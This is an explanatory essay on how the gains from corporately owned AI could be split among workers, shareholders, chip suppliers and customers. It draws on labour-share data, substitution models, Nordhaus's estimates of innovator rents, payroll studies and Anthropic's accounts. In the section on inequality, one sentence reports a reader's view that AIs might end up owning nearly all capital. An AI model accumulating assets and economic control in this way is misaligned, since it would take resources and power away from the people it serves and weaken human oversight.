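# AI owned by corporations and shareholders within an existing state: how the gains are distributed

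## The scenario and the routes by which gains reach people

Corporate ownership of artificial intelligence (AI) within an existing state is one arrangement that economists and governance researchers consider when they ask who would gain from very capable AI. Under this arrangement, private companies build the most advanced systems, ordinary property and company law determines who owns those companies, and an existing government keeps its power to tax and regulate them. A country with this arrangement could end up with cheap AI, rising wages and good public services, or with a few very rich shareholders and a large population whose work has lost most of its value.

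The scenario is close to the current situation. Industry accounts for over 90% of notable AI models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) describes a similar scenario, in which AI companies have shareholders from all over the world and work under a host government's rules. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of work.) He judges that the status quo "already roughly approximates" his model. His ideal version adds to the corporate scenario's three conditions a promise by the host government not to nationalise the companies or single them out for punitive taxes.

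Under nationalisation, the state would own the developers, and their profits would be public money from the start. Ackerman calls for this in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), while Adam Thierer argues against government control in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026). In an international project, several governments would jointly control development, as CERN's member states do with its particle physics laboratory.

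Corporate ownership is a convenient baseline because it continues present arrangements and needs no new institution. Courts already enforce share ownership, and tax offices already collect from companies. Bostrom adds that private investors can supply the money, whereas a national or international project would need huge public funding, and an international one would probably also need a treaty that is slow to negotiate. The arrangement therefore seems easy to start from, but it may not be fair or last. Bostrom expects AI companies with enormous profits and few employees to be tempting targets for expropriation, more so than defence contractors, which protect themselves partly by spreading jobs across important political districts.

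### A household's sum

A person can gain or lose from AI through the things they buy, the work they sell, the assets they own, the tax they pay and what the state gives them. For one household over one year, compared with the same year without AI:

*Net gain = change in wages + change in returns on assets + value of cheaper or better products − change in taxes + change in transfers and public services*

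Most of this is standard accounting. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) expresses an economy's disposable income as after-tax income from capital, wages and AI services, plus a payment from the state. The household version counts AI income as part of returns on assets, since people mostly receive it by owning shares. It also adds the value of products, which money income does not include.

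The wage and asset terms correspond to the labour share of national income, which pays for work, and the capital share, which goes to owners of assets. If a bakery has $100,000 left after buying flour and electricity, and pays $60,000 of it to its staff, its labour share is 60% and its capital share is 40%. The labour share for American businesses outside farming was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026), the lowest level since the series began in 1947. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows a high point of 66.2% at the end of 1960.

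AI explains little of that decline. The same chart shows the labour share mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010, a period that began long before chatbots. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, dates the record low to before the AI boom and reports the economist Gregory Daco's view that recent productivity gains also predate AI. The low starting point still matters because every percentage point that moves from labour to capital shifts income from work, which nearly everyone can sell, to capital, which few people own in quantity.

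People own companies through shares (equity), and a share may carry a claim on profits, a vote, or both. If a company has 100 identical shares and pays out $1 million, someone with one share receives $10,000. An owner's portion of the profits can differ from their portion of the votes. In an example from Bostrom, a class A share carries one vote and a class C share carries 1,000. If every share earns the same profit, an investor with 1,000 class A shares has as many votes as a founder with one class C share but receives 1,000 times as much money.

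The Gini coefficient measures how unevenly something is distributed, from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. If a tenth of the population splits all the wealth equally and everybody else has none, the coefficient is 0.9. Growiec and colleagues give American figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. The figure for shares in listed companies is above 0.9, so stock ownership is about as unequal as wealth in that example. Michael Barr, a governor of the US central bank, reports that the bottom half of American households hold less than 3% of wealth and the top tenth hold 59% (Barr (2026), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*).

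The product term is harder to measure, because many people use AI without paying. Economists try to estimate the consumer surplus, which is the difference between what a product is worth to its users and what they pay. Someone who would pay up to $50 a month for an AI assistant and gets it for $20 has a surplus of $30. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked each American user in the study whether they would give up all such tools for a month in return for a sum picked at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The economists worked out how much compensation users would need from the share who accepted each amount.

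In March 2026 the average value per user was $124.50 a month. For about 115 million users, that comes to $172 billion a year, far more than the $14.2 billion that the economists take as the leading vendors' worldwide consumer revenue in 2025. In *What is generative AI worth?*, Nguyen puts the annual figure at $183 billion by July 2026. The number of users had grown by then, while the average value per user had fallen slightly.

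These figures come from answers to a survey question in an online sample, so the estimate could be too high or too low. People may misjudge what they would really accept, and the calculation caps valuations at $500, though 12% turned down even that amount. The median shows who gains better than the total does. Half of users would give up the tools for about $11.50 a month or less, which is under $140 a year, and a minority of heavy users accounts for most of the surplus. The estimate also leaves out the gains from ordinary goods that become cheaper because their makers use AI, which could in time be much larger.

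### Two invented households

Suppose two households each start with $60,000 a year. One earns all of it in wages. The other owns $1.5 million of shares that return 4%. AI then cuts the first household's wages by 5% and raises the second's returns by a fifth. Each gets $600 of value a year from better and cheaper products. The state takes 20% of any rise in a household's income, reduces its tax by 20% of any fall, and splits the net revenue equally between the two.

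| Dollars a year | Household on wages | Household on shares |
|---|---|---|
| Change in wages | −3,000 | 0 |
| Change in returns on assets | 0 | +12,000 |
| Cheaper or better products | +600 | +600 |
| Effect of taxes | +600 | −2,400 |
| Transfers received | +900 | +900 |
| **Net gain** | **−900** | **+11,100** |

Together the households are $10,200 better off, but the household on wages is still worse off than before. If the tax rate were raised to 32%, with the same equal split, that household would break even and the household on shares would keep the entire $10,200.

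The example makes compensation look easier than it would be because it pairs one large shareholder with one wage earner. Wage earners vastly outnumber people with $1.5 million in shares, so the revenue from each shareholder would have to be divided among many households. However, many households have both wages and a pension fund, and for them a loss in one source of income would partly offset a gain in another.

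### Three questions that separate the versions

*Does AI assist workers or replace them?* Economists call two inputs complements if more of one makes the other more valuable, as with an accountant and a spreadsheet, and substitutes if one can take the other's place, as may be the case with a translator and a translation program. Barr describes an experiment in which AI cut the time college-educated professionals needed for writing assignments by 40% and improved the quality by 18%. Those who had done worst without AI improved the most. He finds little evidence so far of job losses across the economy, but some evidence that young people find it harder to enter certain occupations.

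Faster work doesn't automatically mean better pay. An employer can pass the gain on through wages or shorter hours, use it to expand, or cut staff and keep the surplus, as *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out. The effect also differs between workers. In the model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026), wages fall for people whom AI can replace, because an employer won't pay them more than the price of AI that does the same job. Wages grow in line with the economy for doctors, teachers and others whom AI helps but cannot replace. The engineers who build AI do better still. The extreme case is transformative AI, which could do every economically essential task without people. In the framework of Growiec and colleagues, the labour share then falls towards zero, and households that had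 relied on wages would depend on products, transfers and whatever assets they could acquire.

*Do AI companies keep their profits or compete them away?* Part of a company's profit may be economic rent, which is income above what was needed to bring an input into use. Say a company could cover all its costs, including a normal return for investors, by charging $10 a month for an AI assistant, but charges $25 because customers have no good alternative. The extra $15 is rent. If rivals push the price down to $10, customers keep the $15 as consumer surplus. There is some historical reason to expect this. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators kept only about 3% of the social returns from major technological advances in the second half of the twentieth century. According to Barr, AI might be different because training it takes vast amounts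 of data and computing power, which favours large firms, and because the leaders can use their own AI to develop the next generation faster.

The state can redistribute the gains by paying cash, providing services or giving people assets of their own (Trammell and Ho, 2026, *Controlling the capital after AGI*). Trammell and Ho argue that a much higher capital's share of income would tend to raise inequality greatly even if many well-paid jobs survived. If the jobs disappeared too, people who entered the transition with little saved would have no way to support themselves without redistribution.

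The two households can illustrate the eight possible combinations, with a total gain of $10,200 in each. Where AI assists workers, wages rise by $3,000 instead of falling, and returns rise by $6,000 instead of $12,000. Where companies compete, five-sixths of the rise in returns becomes lower prices, which benefit both households equally. Redistribution means the 20% tax and equal payment used above; without it, both are zero.

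| AI and workers | AI companies' profits | Without redistribution: wages / shares | With redistribution: wages / shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces | Kept | −$2,400 / +$12,600 | −$900 / +$11,100 |
| Replaces | Competed away | +$2,600 / +$7,600 | +$3,100 / +$7,100 |
| Assists | Kept | +$3,600 / +$6,600 | +$3,900 / +$6,300 |
| Assists | Competed away | +$6,100 / +$4,100 | +$5,900 / +$4,300 |

With these numbers, competition helps the household on wages more than the tax does, even when AI replaces workers. In the bottom row, the flat tax moves $200 away from the household on wages, because that household's income has risen more. Other numbers would give other rankings, so the main result is the general pattern that the same total can leave wage earners well ahead of where they began or behind it.

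The three answers are also probably not independent, although the table presents them that way. Jackson and Kanik find that a monopolist raises the price of AI and so slows its spread. Replaceable workers then lose less than they would under competition, but the economy produces less to share. Market structure also changes where the compensation can come from. In their model, the monopolist's profits are at first too small to cover the workers' losses, so the state must also tax the well-paid people who build AI. A tax on profits becomes enough only as AI grows more productive.

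## How AI shifts income from work to capital

How much of a country's income still reaches people as wages depends on whether AI assists people or replaces them. Growiec and colleagues model these two possibilities with a pair of equations. In their model, producing anything takes physical capital, K, and cognitive input, S. Physical capital includes buildings, computers, robots and other equipment. Cognitive input is whatever directs that capital, such as the person or program driving a lorry. It can come from human cognitive work, H, from AI, or from both.

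$$Y = \left(\alpha K^{\theta} + (1-\alpha)S^{\theta}\right)^{1/\theta}, \qquad \theta < 0$$

$$S = \left(\beta H^{\omega} + (1-\beta)AI^{\omega}\right)^{1/\omega}, \qquad \omega < 0 \ \text{ or } \ 0 < \omega \le 1$$

Y is the economy's output. The weights α and β, both between 0 and 1, set how much capital counts relative to cognitive input and how much human work counts relative to AI. The exponents θ and ω set how easily one input can replace the other. Economists call this a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. When the exponent is negative, the inputs are complements, and the slower-growing one takes a rising share of the income. When it is positive, they are substitutes, and the faster-growing one does. At exactly 1 they are perfect substitutes, so a unit of AI replaces the same amount of human work however much AI there already is.

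Growiec and colleagues keep θ negative throughout because even excellent instructions produce little without machines to carry them out. The effect on workers therefore depends mostly on ω.

Suppose each input earns what one more unit of it would add to output. (The model needs this to hold only roughly.) The human share of all cognitive income is then:

$$\frac{\beta H^{\omega}}{\beta H^{\omega} + (1-\beta)AI^{\omega}}$$

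If human work and AI have equal weights and there is one unit of each, people earn half of the cognitive income for any value of the exponent. In this example, AI then grows to nine units while human work stays at one.

| Exponent ω | Total cognitive input S | Human share of cognitive income | Human income, in units of S |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (complements) | 1.8 | 90% | 1.62 |
| 0.5 (imperfect substitutes) | 4.0 | 25% | 1.00 |
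| 1 (perfect substitutes) | 5.0 | 10% | 0.50 |

The same growth in AI can leave people with 90% of the income or with 10%, depending on how well AI substitutes for human work. Human income starts at 0.50 in every row. When AI is an imperfect substitute, human income doubles to 1.00 even though the human share halves, so a falling labour share does not by itself mean falling wages.

Growiec and colleagues work out the eventual shares of total income in three cases. In the first, AI remains a tool that people must use (ω below zero). In the second, it takes over some essential tasks completely while others still need people. In the third, it becomes transformative, able to do every essential task alone (ω above zero).

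| Case | Physical capital | Human cognitive work | AI services |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a tool | Settles between 0 and 1 | Everything else | Falls to 0 |
| Partial automation | Settles between 0 and 1 | Everything else | Falls to 0 |
| Transformative AI | Rises to 1 | Falls to 0 | Falls to 0 |

AI services end up earning nothing even where AI is extremely useful. Where people remain necessary, AI becomes so plentiful relative to them that its price falls faster than its use grows. Partial automation raises output much further than tool AI does, but the income still ends up with capital and the people doing the remaining tasks. With transformative AI, hardware replaces people as the scarce input, because companies can copy software onto any suitable computer. AI services' share of income may rise sharply for a while before that happens.

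### Whether capital's share would reach 100%

With equal weights and θ at −1, capital's share of income simplifies to S/(K+S). It is 50% when K and S are equal and 90% when S is nine times K. The share approaches 100% only if S keeps outgrowing K indefinitely. If S grew by 30% a year and K by 20%, capital's share would take about 27 years to climb from 50% to 90%. If both grew by 30%, the share would stay at 50%.

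Growiec and colleagues themselves expect capital, cognitive input and output all to grow at the same rate in the long run, which would keep the ratio of S to K constant, and therefore capital's share too. This is hard to square with a share that tends to one. The share would tend to one if AI software kept improving faster than anyone could build computers and robots. But a shortage of hardware also gives investors a reason to build more. In the example, an extra unit of capital adds 0.5 to output when K and S are equal and 1.62 when S is nine times K.

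This problem does not change the conclusion that the labour share falls to zero. If AI can do every essential task and keeps growing faster than human work, people's share of cognitive income vanishes whatever happens to K. It is still unclear whether the income workers lose would go to the owners of hardware or the owners of AI software. The economists' preference for redistributing physical capital over taxing AI use depends on it going to the owners of hardware.

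The ratio of S to K also affects the level of wages. If AI and human work are perfect substitutes, an extra unit of human work adds 0.25 to output as long as K and S grow together, so wages stay flat while the economy grows. If S grows to nine times K, the figure falls to 0.01, a drop of 96%. People who compete directly with AI would therefore be much better off if machines were plentiful.

### Why inequality would follow ownership

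If almost all income came from assets, the distribution of income would come to resemble the distribution of assets. The best-known recent version of this argument is *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. It starts from Thomas Piketty's 2013 book *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*. Piketty argued that rich people save more of their income and earn higher returns, so inequality keeps growing unless strong redistribution, war or spendthrift heirs interrupt it.

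Trammell and Patel think that Piketty was probably wrong about the past. They argue that as the rich accumulated capital, each unit earned less and workers became more valuable, much as a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. This limited how much accumulation could increase inequality. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the US economy. Robots that can use the hammers themselves would remove this limit, because extra capital would stay productive without extra people. Capital's share of income, historically between 20% and 40% in rich countries, would then rise towards 100%.

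If everyone held the same mix of assets, the American Gini coefficient for income would then rise from 0.42 to about 0.75, the present figure for wealth. Trammell and Patel expect a higher figure, because company shares would gain the most and poorer households hold much of their wealth in ordinary housing. They suggest that the coefficient could settle at about 0.95. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Their estimate assumes that everyone has the same tax rate, savings rate and rate of return. In practice the rich tend to save more and can invest in private companies that are closed to small savers, so the gap could keep widening. Trammell and Patel conclude that a global, progressive tax on capital or its income would be essentially the only way to contain inequality. They later added that a tax on consumption could equalise incomes after tax, while slowing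 growth to a similar degree.

The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, finds it plausible that AI will raise capital's share of income, but objects to the inference that the share will therefore reach 100%. For labour's share to reach zero, either people must have no comparative advantage in any task, or capital must accumulate without end. Endless accumulation requires the return on capital to stay above what investors demand, however much capital already exists.

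Fast technical progress makes this harder because it makes equipment obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want another 3% for waiting, investment is no longer worthwhile once the annual return falls below 33%. Albrecht therefore describes a middle outcome in which capital's share stops rising at 50%, 60% or 70% and wages still matter.

Albrecht's objection is a good one against the claim that easy substitution automatically drives labour's share of income to zero. It is weaker against the claim that labour's share will fall. Albrecht's stopping point assumes that the productivity of capital is fixed, while Growiec and colleagues let AI keep improving. As computation got cheaper, it could then outgrow human work even if the total value of the hardware stopped rising.

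Albrecht also argues that a capital tax would hurt the workers whom Trammell and Patel want to protect. If savers insist on a certain return after tax, they build less capital when the tax goes up, and wages fall because each worker has less equipment. A worldwide tax would stop owners from moving capital abroad, but they could still choose not to build it. Trammell and Patel accept that the tax would slow growth. The dispute about wages is partly about timing, because Albrecht's argument is strongest while wages are still a large part of income and weak once they have nearly disappeared. He also reports replies from Séb Krier, who likewise regards the zero-labour economy as a knife-edge case, and Basil Halperin, who points out that governments could tax consumption or land instead.

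Zvi Mowshowitz complains that economists often leave key assumptions in these debates unstated, and that these assumptions can be "false or even absurd" (Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*). A reader commenting on Trammell and Patel's essay disputes one such assumption, that humans would go on owning the capital. The reader expects AIs to understand new kinds of assets better than human investors do, and so to end up with nearly all of them. Growiec and colleagues consider a version of this, noting that it makes no difference to the incomes of a country's population whether foreigners or autonomous AIs keep the profits. The corporate scenario assumes that courts go on enforcing human ownership, so this objection is about whether the scenario would last.

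### Tasks that still need people

The argument that wages will stay high assumes that automation will be only partial. The economist William Baumol observed that a string quartet needs as many players as it did two centuries ago, yet musicians' pay has risen along with everyone else's, because otherwise they would leave for industries where productivity has grown. As a result, live music has become more expensive relative to manufactured goods, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease.

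Suppose a clinic visit takes $30 of record-keeping and $30 of nursing. If AI cuts the cost of record-keeping to $1, nursing goes from half of the visit's cost to 97%. Visits also become cheaper, so patients want more of them, and clinics compete for nurses. The economist Charles Jones calls tasks like nursing, which are hard to automate but essential to the final product, "weak links." Citing Jones, Growiec and colleagues expect wages to rise significantly for people whose jobs consist of weak links.

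Trammell and Patel agree that wages would do well for as long as labour remains a bottleneck. They compare capital to water in a desert. The owner of one oasis can charge a high price, but if all the owners keep digging until the desert is a swamp, the price falls so far that they earn less in total than before. Most of the benefit goes to the people who use the water. Similarly, if AI is plentiful and people are still necessary, labour's share of income could even rise.

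The disagreement is about how long the weak links would stay weak. Trammell and Patel argue that high wages for the remaining human tasks would make automating them ever more profitable, so a machine that costs too much today would eventually pay for itself. The machine also doesn't have to do the same thing as the person, as long as customers accept its product as a reasonable alternative and don't shift their spending to the human version as the automated one gets cheaper. Most people might accept an automated alternative for bookkeeping but refuse it for childcare or live sport. The long-run labour share would then depend on how much they spend on services where they insist on a person. Nobody can infer this from present spending, because most of the alternatives don't exist yet.

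High average wages could also hide large losses. In Jackson and Kanik's model, the workers whom AI replaces stay employed but move to other tasks at lower pay. During this transition, the ratio between the wages of people who build AI and the wages of people whom it can replace depends only on how productive AI is, not on how many workers are in each group. Retraining a translator as an engineer would therefore help the translator but would not narrow the pay gap for other replaceable workers. Growiec and colleagues suggest that manual workers may fare better than office workers for a time, because a shortage of capable robots may delay their replacement.

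### The falling labour share

The American labour share fell to 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, a tenth of a percentage point below the record low set the previous quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. It had held roughly steady at between 60% and 65% from the Second World War until early this century (Reuters, *Fed's Barr*, 2026). It was 63.9% at the start of 2000 (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026), and judging by Phillips's chart, about seven points of the eleven-point fall since then had happened by around 2010. GDN Online lists weaker unions and the move of manufacturing jobs abroad among the longer-running causes.

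The most recent figures are more consistent with an effect from AI. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, output per hour rose by 2.4% and hourly pay by only 0.7% after inflation, according to the Bureau. The two rates use different price indices, so the gap between them is approximate. Profits per unit of output at non-financial corporations rose by 18.7%. But productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, barely above the average of 2.2% since 1947.

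Even a fall that AI had clearly caused would not show which of the three cases lies ahead, because AI's share of income rises at first in all of them. A better test would compare what AI earns with what human cognitive work earns. In the model, that ratio is:

$$\frac{1-\beta}{\beta}\left(\frac{AI}{H}\right)^{\omega}$$

If the ratio kept rising as AI became abundant, that would be evidence that ω is positive and that AI replaces people. If it rose and then fell, people would still be the bottleneck. The test is not easy to run yet. Growiec and colleagues think AI companies are probably charging low prices to grow quickly, so current revenue may understate AI's share. The ratio can also rise because AI becomes useful for more tasks, which changes β rather than ω.

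Older evidence is mixed. Growiec and colleagues cite work by Jabłońska showing that digital software has complemented human cognitive work in recent decades. They also cite Minniti and colleagues, who found that AI development lowers the labour share across European regions.

### Jobs and pay so far

The most detailed American evidence comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month, from January 2021 to June 2026, at a fixed set of firms that use the payroll company ADP. It divided occupations into five groups according to how much of the work AI could affect. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and by about 4% even in the most exposed group.

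Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). This gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

The details fit the distinction between substitutes and complements quite well. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data on how people work with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to separate occupations where users mostly hand tasks over to it from those where they mostly work alongside it. The declines are concentrated in the first group, while employment in the second is flat or rising, especially for experienced people. Employers mainly hired fewer young workers rather than losing more of the ones they had, and base pay did not adjust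 in the same way.

The three economists do not present this as proof that AI caused the gap. Occupations more and less exposed to AI had begun to diverge before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when they control for education, and it is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP sample, which contains too many large firms. But exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, and the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. I think no single one of these facts is enough to conclude that AI has affected entry-level hiring, but together they make it plausible.

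*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), by contrast, rules out effects of AI chatbots larger than 2% on earnings or recorded hours in Denmark two years after ChatGPT's launch. The study linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations to monthly administrative records up to December 2024. It compared how outcomes changed with chatbot adoption, both for individual workers and for whole workplaces. Most employers in these occupations had adopted chatbots in some form, and workers reported being more productive. Employers had reorganised tasks rather than substantially changing pay or hours.

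*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reports that Humlum and Vestergaard also looked at early-career employment in Denmark and found that AI adoption was not the main cause of its decline. This matters because a study of people who already have jobs could miss those whom nobody hired. The same review cites an earlier paper in which Chandar, one of the three economists behind the ADP study, found no systematic difference between more and less exposed occupations in a large US household survey. The Danish records end 18 months before the ADP data, and AI systems improved a great deal in between.

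Weak evidence suggests that pay for new recruits has begun to lag in industries exposed to generative AI. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses public American data to compare the earnings of new hires in exposed and other industries. Young recruits' earnings rose by about 3.7 percentage points less in exposed industries than elsewhere, while older recruits' earnings rose by about 1.0 point less. The 2.7-point difference between the age groups has a standard error of 1.7, so it could easily be chance.

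These studies can detect whether employers are replacing people in particular jobs, but they cannot estimate ω for the whole economy. They compare exposed occupations with less exposed ones, which cancels out any effect that reaches both, such as cheaper goods or stronger demand for the work that displaced people move into. They also cannot test the transformative case, because people are still essential to production.

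These models simplify the labour market. Growiec and colleagues treat human cognitive work as one quantity, with no difference between a graduate and a manager, and in Jackson and Kanik's model wages fall while everyone stays employed. In the ADP records, however, hiring has changed before pay. If that continued, the labour share could fall for years while the wages of people already in work held up, and people trying to start a career could bear most of the loss.

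## How AI revenue is divided among developers, suppliers and customers

Income that moves from workers to capital does not necessarily go to the companies that develop AI. If rivals push prices down to cost, developers can build something very valuable and earn little more than a normal return, while their customers keep most of the gain.

### How much innovators usually keep

*Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus, 2004) estimated that American innovators kept about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. The estimate includes only profits above a normal return on investment and risk, so it measures economic rent.

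His model starts with an invention that makes something cheaper to produce. Say it cuts the cost of a lamp from $10 to $6, and the inventor can keep a fraction α of the saving. If α is 7%, the lamp sells for $6.28. The inventor gets 28 cents and the buyer saves $3.72. The inventor's advantage then shrinks at a rate λ each year, as rivals copy the idea or replace it with a better one. If productivity grows at a steady rate h, the extra profit margin settles at:

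$$\mu = \frac{\alpha h}{\lambda - h}$$

Because α can't be observed directly, Nordhaus inferred it from how much capital owners' income rose relative to total costs when productivity grew faster. Eight versions of the calculation gave values between 5.9% and 10.4%, and he settled on 7%. λ was harder to estimate from the data, so he assumed 20% a year, a rate consistent with how quickly companies let patents lapse.

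The last step is to add up the gains over time. Nordhaus assumed an economy growing at 3% a year and a discount rate of 10%. In a simplified version of the sum, the innovator's share of all present and future gains is:

$$\frac{\alpha\,(0.10-0.03)}{\lambda+0.10-0.03} = \frac{0.07\times 0.07}{0.27} \approx 1.8\%$$

This is close to Nordhaus's estimate of 2.2% and within his range of 1.3% to 3.3%. The share is small because society keeps benefiting from a cheaper lamp long after the inventor has lost control of the idea.

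By the same calculation, if developers kept half of the first year's gains but still lost a fifth of their advantage every year, their share would be 13%. If they lost only 5% of it a year, their share would more than double, to 29%.

Nordhaus's figure is also an average across very different industries. Drug companies with patents keep a good deal of the value they create, while farmers have had fast productivity growth without high profits. *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus 2005), a later version of the study, covered major industries separately and reached the same general conclusion.

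He expected information technology to be especially hard to profit from, because information is expensive to produce and cheap to copy. His example was the encyclopedia, which once took many scholars and editors to imitate and later became almost free. AI fits this description only partly. Anyone who has a trained model's file can copy it, but developers can keep the file secret and sell access to the model, and every answer uses computing power.

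The 2.2% also leaves out a lot of capital income. An industry that needs hundreds of billions of dollars of equipment must pay its investors a normal return even if nobody earns any rent. The owners of data centres would therefore still receive a large income under perfect competition between AI companies.

Investors have overestimated innovators' profits before. The value of American internet and computer companies rose by nearly $6 trillion between 1995 and 2000. Nordhaus calculated that this could make sense if the companies kept most of the gains from their innovations (he gives 90% in the text and half in a footnote). If they kept 7%, the increase should have been about $410 billion. *The AGI Windfall Mirage* (Graylin, 2026) gives the example of Cisco, which made networking equipment. Its shares fell by more than 86% after March 2000 and did not regain their peak until December 2025,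 although its revenue kept growing and the internet became as important as investors had hoped.

### A dollar of AI revenue

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published unusually detailed accounts because it plans to sell shares to the public. In the second quarter of 2026 it took in $11.6 billion in revenue and spent $5.6 billion of it on computing power, or about 48 cents of each dollar (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). Staff and other costs took another 43 cents, and 8 cents was operating profit.

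The 48 cents go mostly to cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which own the data centres. According to Tully, chips and other equipment make up around 80% of a data centre's cost. Much of that money goes to Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, although Google and Amazon design their own. Nvidia pays manufacturers, mainly the Taiwanese company TSMC, to make its chips.

Nvidia keeps far more of its revenue than Anthropic does. *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (Xinhua, 2026) reports quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion and net income of $65.3 billion, or 56 cents of after-tax profit per dollar of revenue. If all of the profit came from selling products, the other 44 cents went to the manufacturers, Nvidia's staff and the tax authorities.

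The table follows one dollar of Anthropic's revenue through its supply chain. The first two rows come from Anthropic's accounts. The other rows are based on the assumptions that the cloud provider keeps a quarter of what it receives, spends 80% of its outlay on equipment, and buys all of that equipment from Nvidia. The cloud provider's margin is invented, and assuming that all the equipment comes from Nvidia makes Nvidia's share too large.

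| Where the dollar ends up | Cents (rounded) |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's operating profit | 8 |
| Anthropic's staff and other costs | 43 |
| Cloud provider's profit | 12 |
| Nvidia's profit | 16 |
| Chip manufacturers, Nvidia's staff and taxes | 13 |
| Buildings, electricity and running the data centre | 7 |

On these assumptions, Nvidia earns about twice as much from Anthropic's customers as Anthropic does. Electricity is essential but accounts for only a small part of each dollar customers spend. Suppose a chip costs $30,000, lasts five years and draws one kilowatt, including cooling. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, it uses about $700 of electricity a year, compared with $6,000 a year for the chip itself. An energy supplier could still earn economic rent where a power shortage is delaying new data centres.

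Nvidia collects its profit when it sells a chip, while the cloud provider and the developer need years of AI revenue to recover the cost. Nvidia's quarterly revenue is nearly seven times Anthropic's, though leading developers are not the only source of demand. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Lenders also receive part of the revenue. According to Epoch AI, banks, insurers and credit funds lend money for Anthropic's chips, and Broadcom and Google, which gain from the sales, make repayment more dependable. Some suppliers also own shares in the developers, so they receive part of any profit those developers make.

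### High margins and enormous commitments

Anthropic is already very profitable by gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers. In the first half of 2026, that cost was $2.4 billion on revenue of $16.28 billion, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). The resulting margin is 85%, the figure also given in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* (Palazzolo). Epoch AI had relied on a reported gross margin of 40% for 2025, though the two figures may define costs differently.

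Most of the compute is used to develop the next models. Kahn puts spending on this at $9.7 billion for the half-year. That figure is more likely to be total compute spending, because adding the $2.4 billion spent on serving customers would be hard to reconcile with Tully's quarterly figures. Even if it is the total, around three-quarters of the compute went to uses other than serving customers.

Anthropic's revenue rose by 47% to $17.0 billion in the third quarter, but it went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. The company explained that it had spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term agreements, which cost significantly more than its long-term ones, and had taken $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' donations, as quoted by Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Excluding the donation charges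 and the shares that Anthropic gives its staff, the margin fell from 19% to 15%, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. This adjusted margin overstates what outside shareholders get, because giving shares to employees reduces the fraction of the company that outsiders own.

Anthropic has also promised to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. That equals 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Rijo reports that $121.3 billion of the total is due to Google's cloud business. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, reports that an earlier draft of the prospectus listed $110 billion for Amazon, $31.4 billion for Microsoft and $161.2 billion in equipment leases tied to Broadcom. If Anthropic uses less of Google's capacity than it promised, it must pay for the shortfall. Tully found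 that 70% of the largest contracts by value, which then totalled $630 billion, could not be cancelled.

Anthropic's customers have made no comparable promise. Many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, and in June 2026 the company had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, Kahn reports. Suppliers therefore have a firm claim on future AI revenue, while the developer's shareholders get whatever is left. If a company has revenue of $100 and a fixed compute bill of $50, a 30% fall in prices with no change in use cuts what is left from $50 to $20.

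### Will developers' profits last?

High training costs protect developers from newcomers, who must spend billions before they have any customers, but do less to protect existing developers from each other. Once a company has trained a model, serving an extra dollar of sales costs it perhaps 15 cents, so it can gain from cutting its price deeply to win a rival's customers. High fixed costs could therefore lead to an industry with few companies and fierce price wars, as in air travel.

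A shortage of compute makes price wars less likely, because a developer with no spare chips cannot take on its rivals' customers. But the benefit goes mainly to whoever controls the chips. Anthropic's long-term compute contracts are partly an attempt to keep more of that benefit, but they could become a burden if compute gets cheaper.

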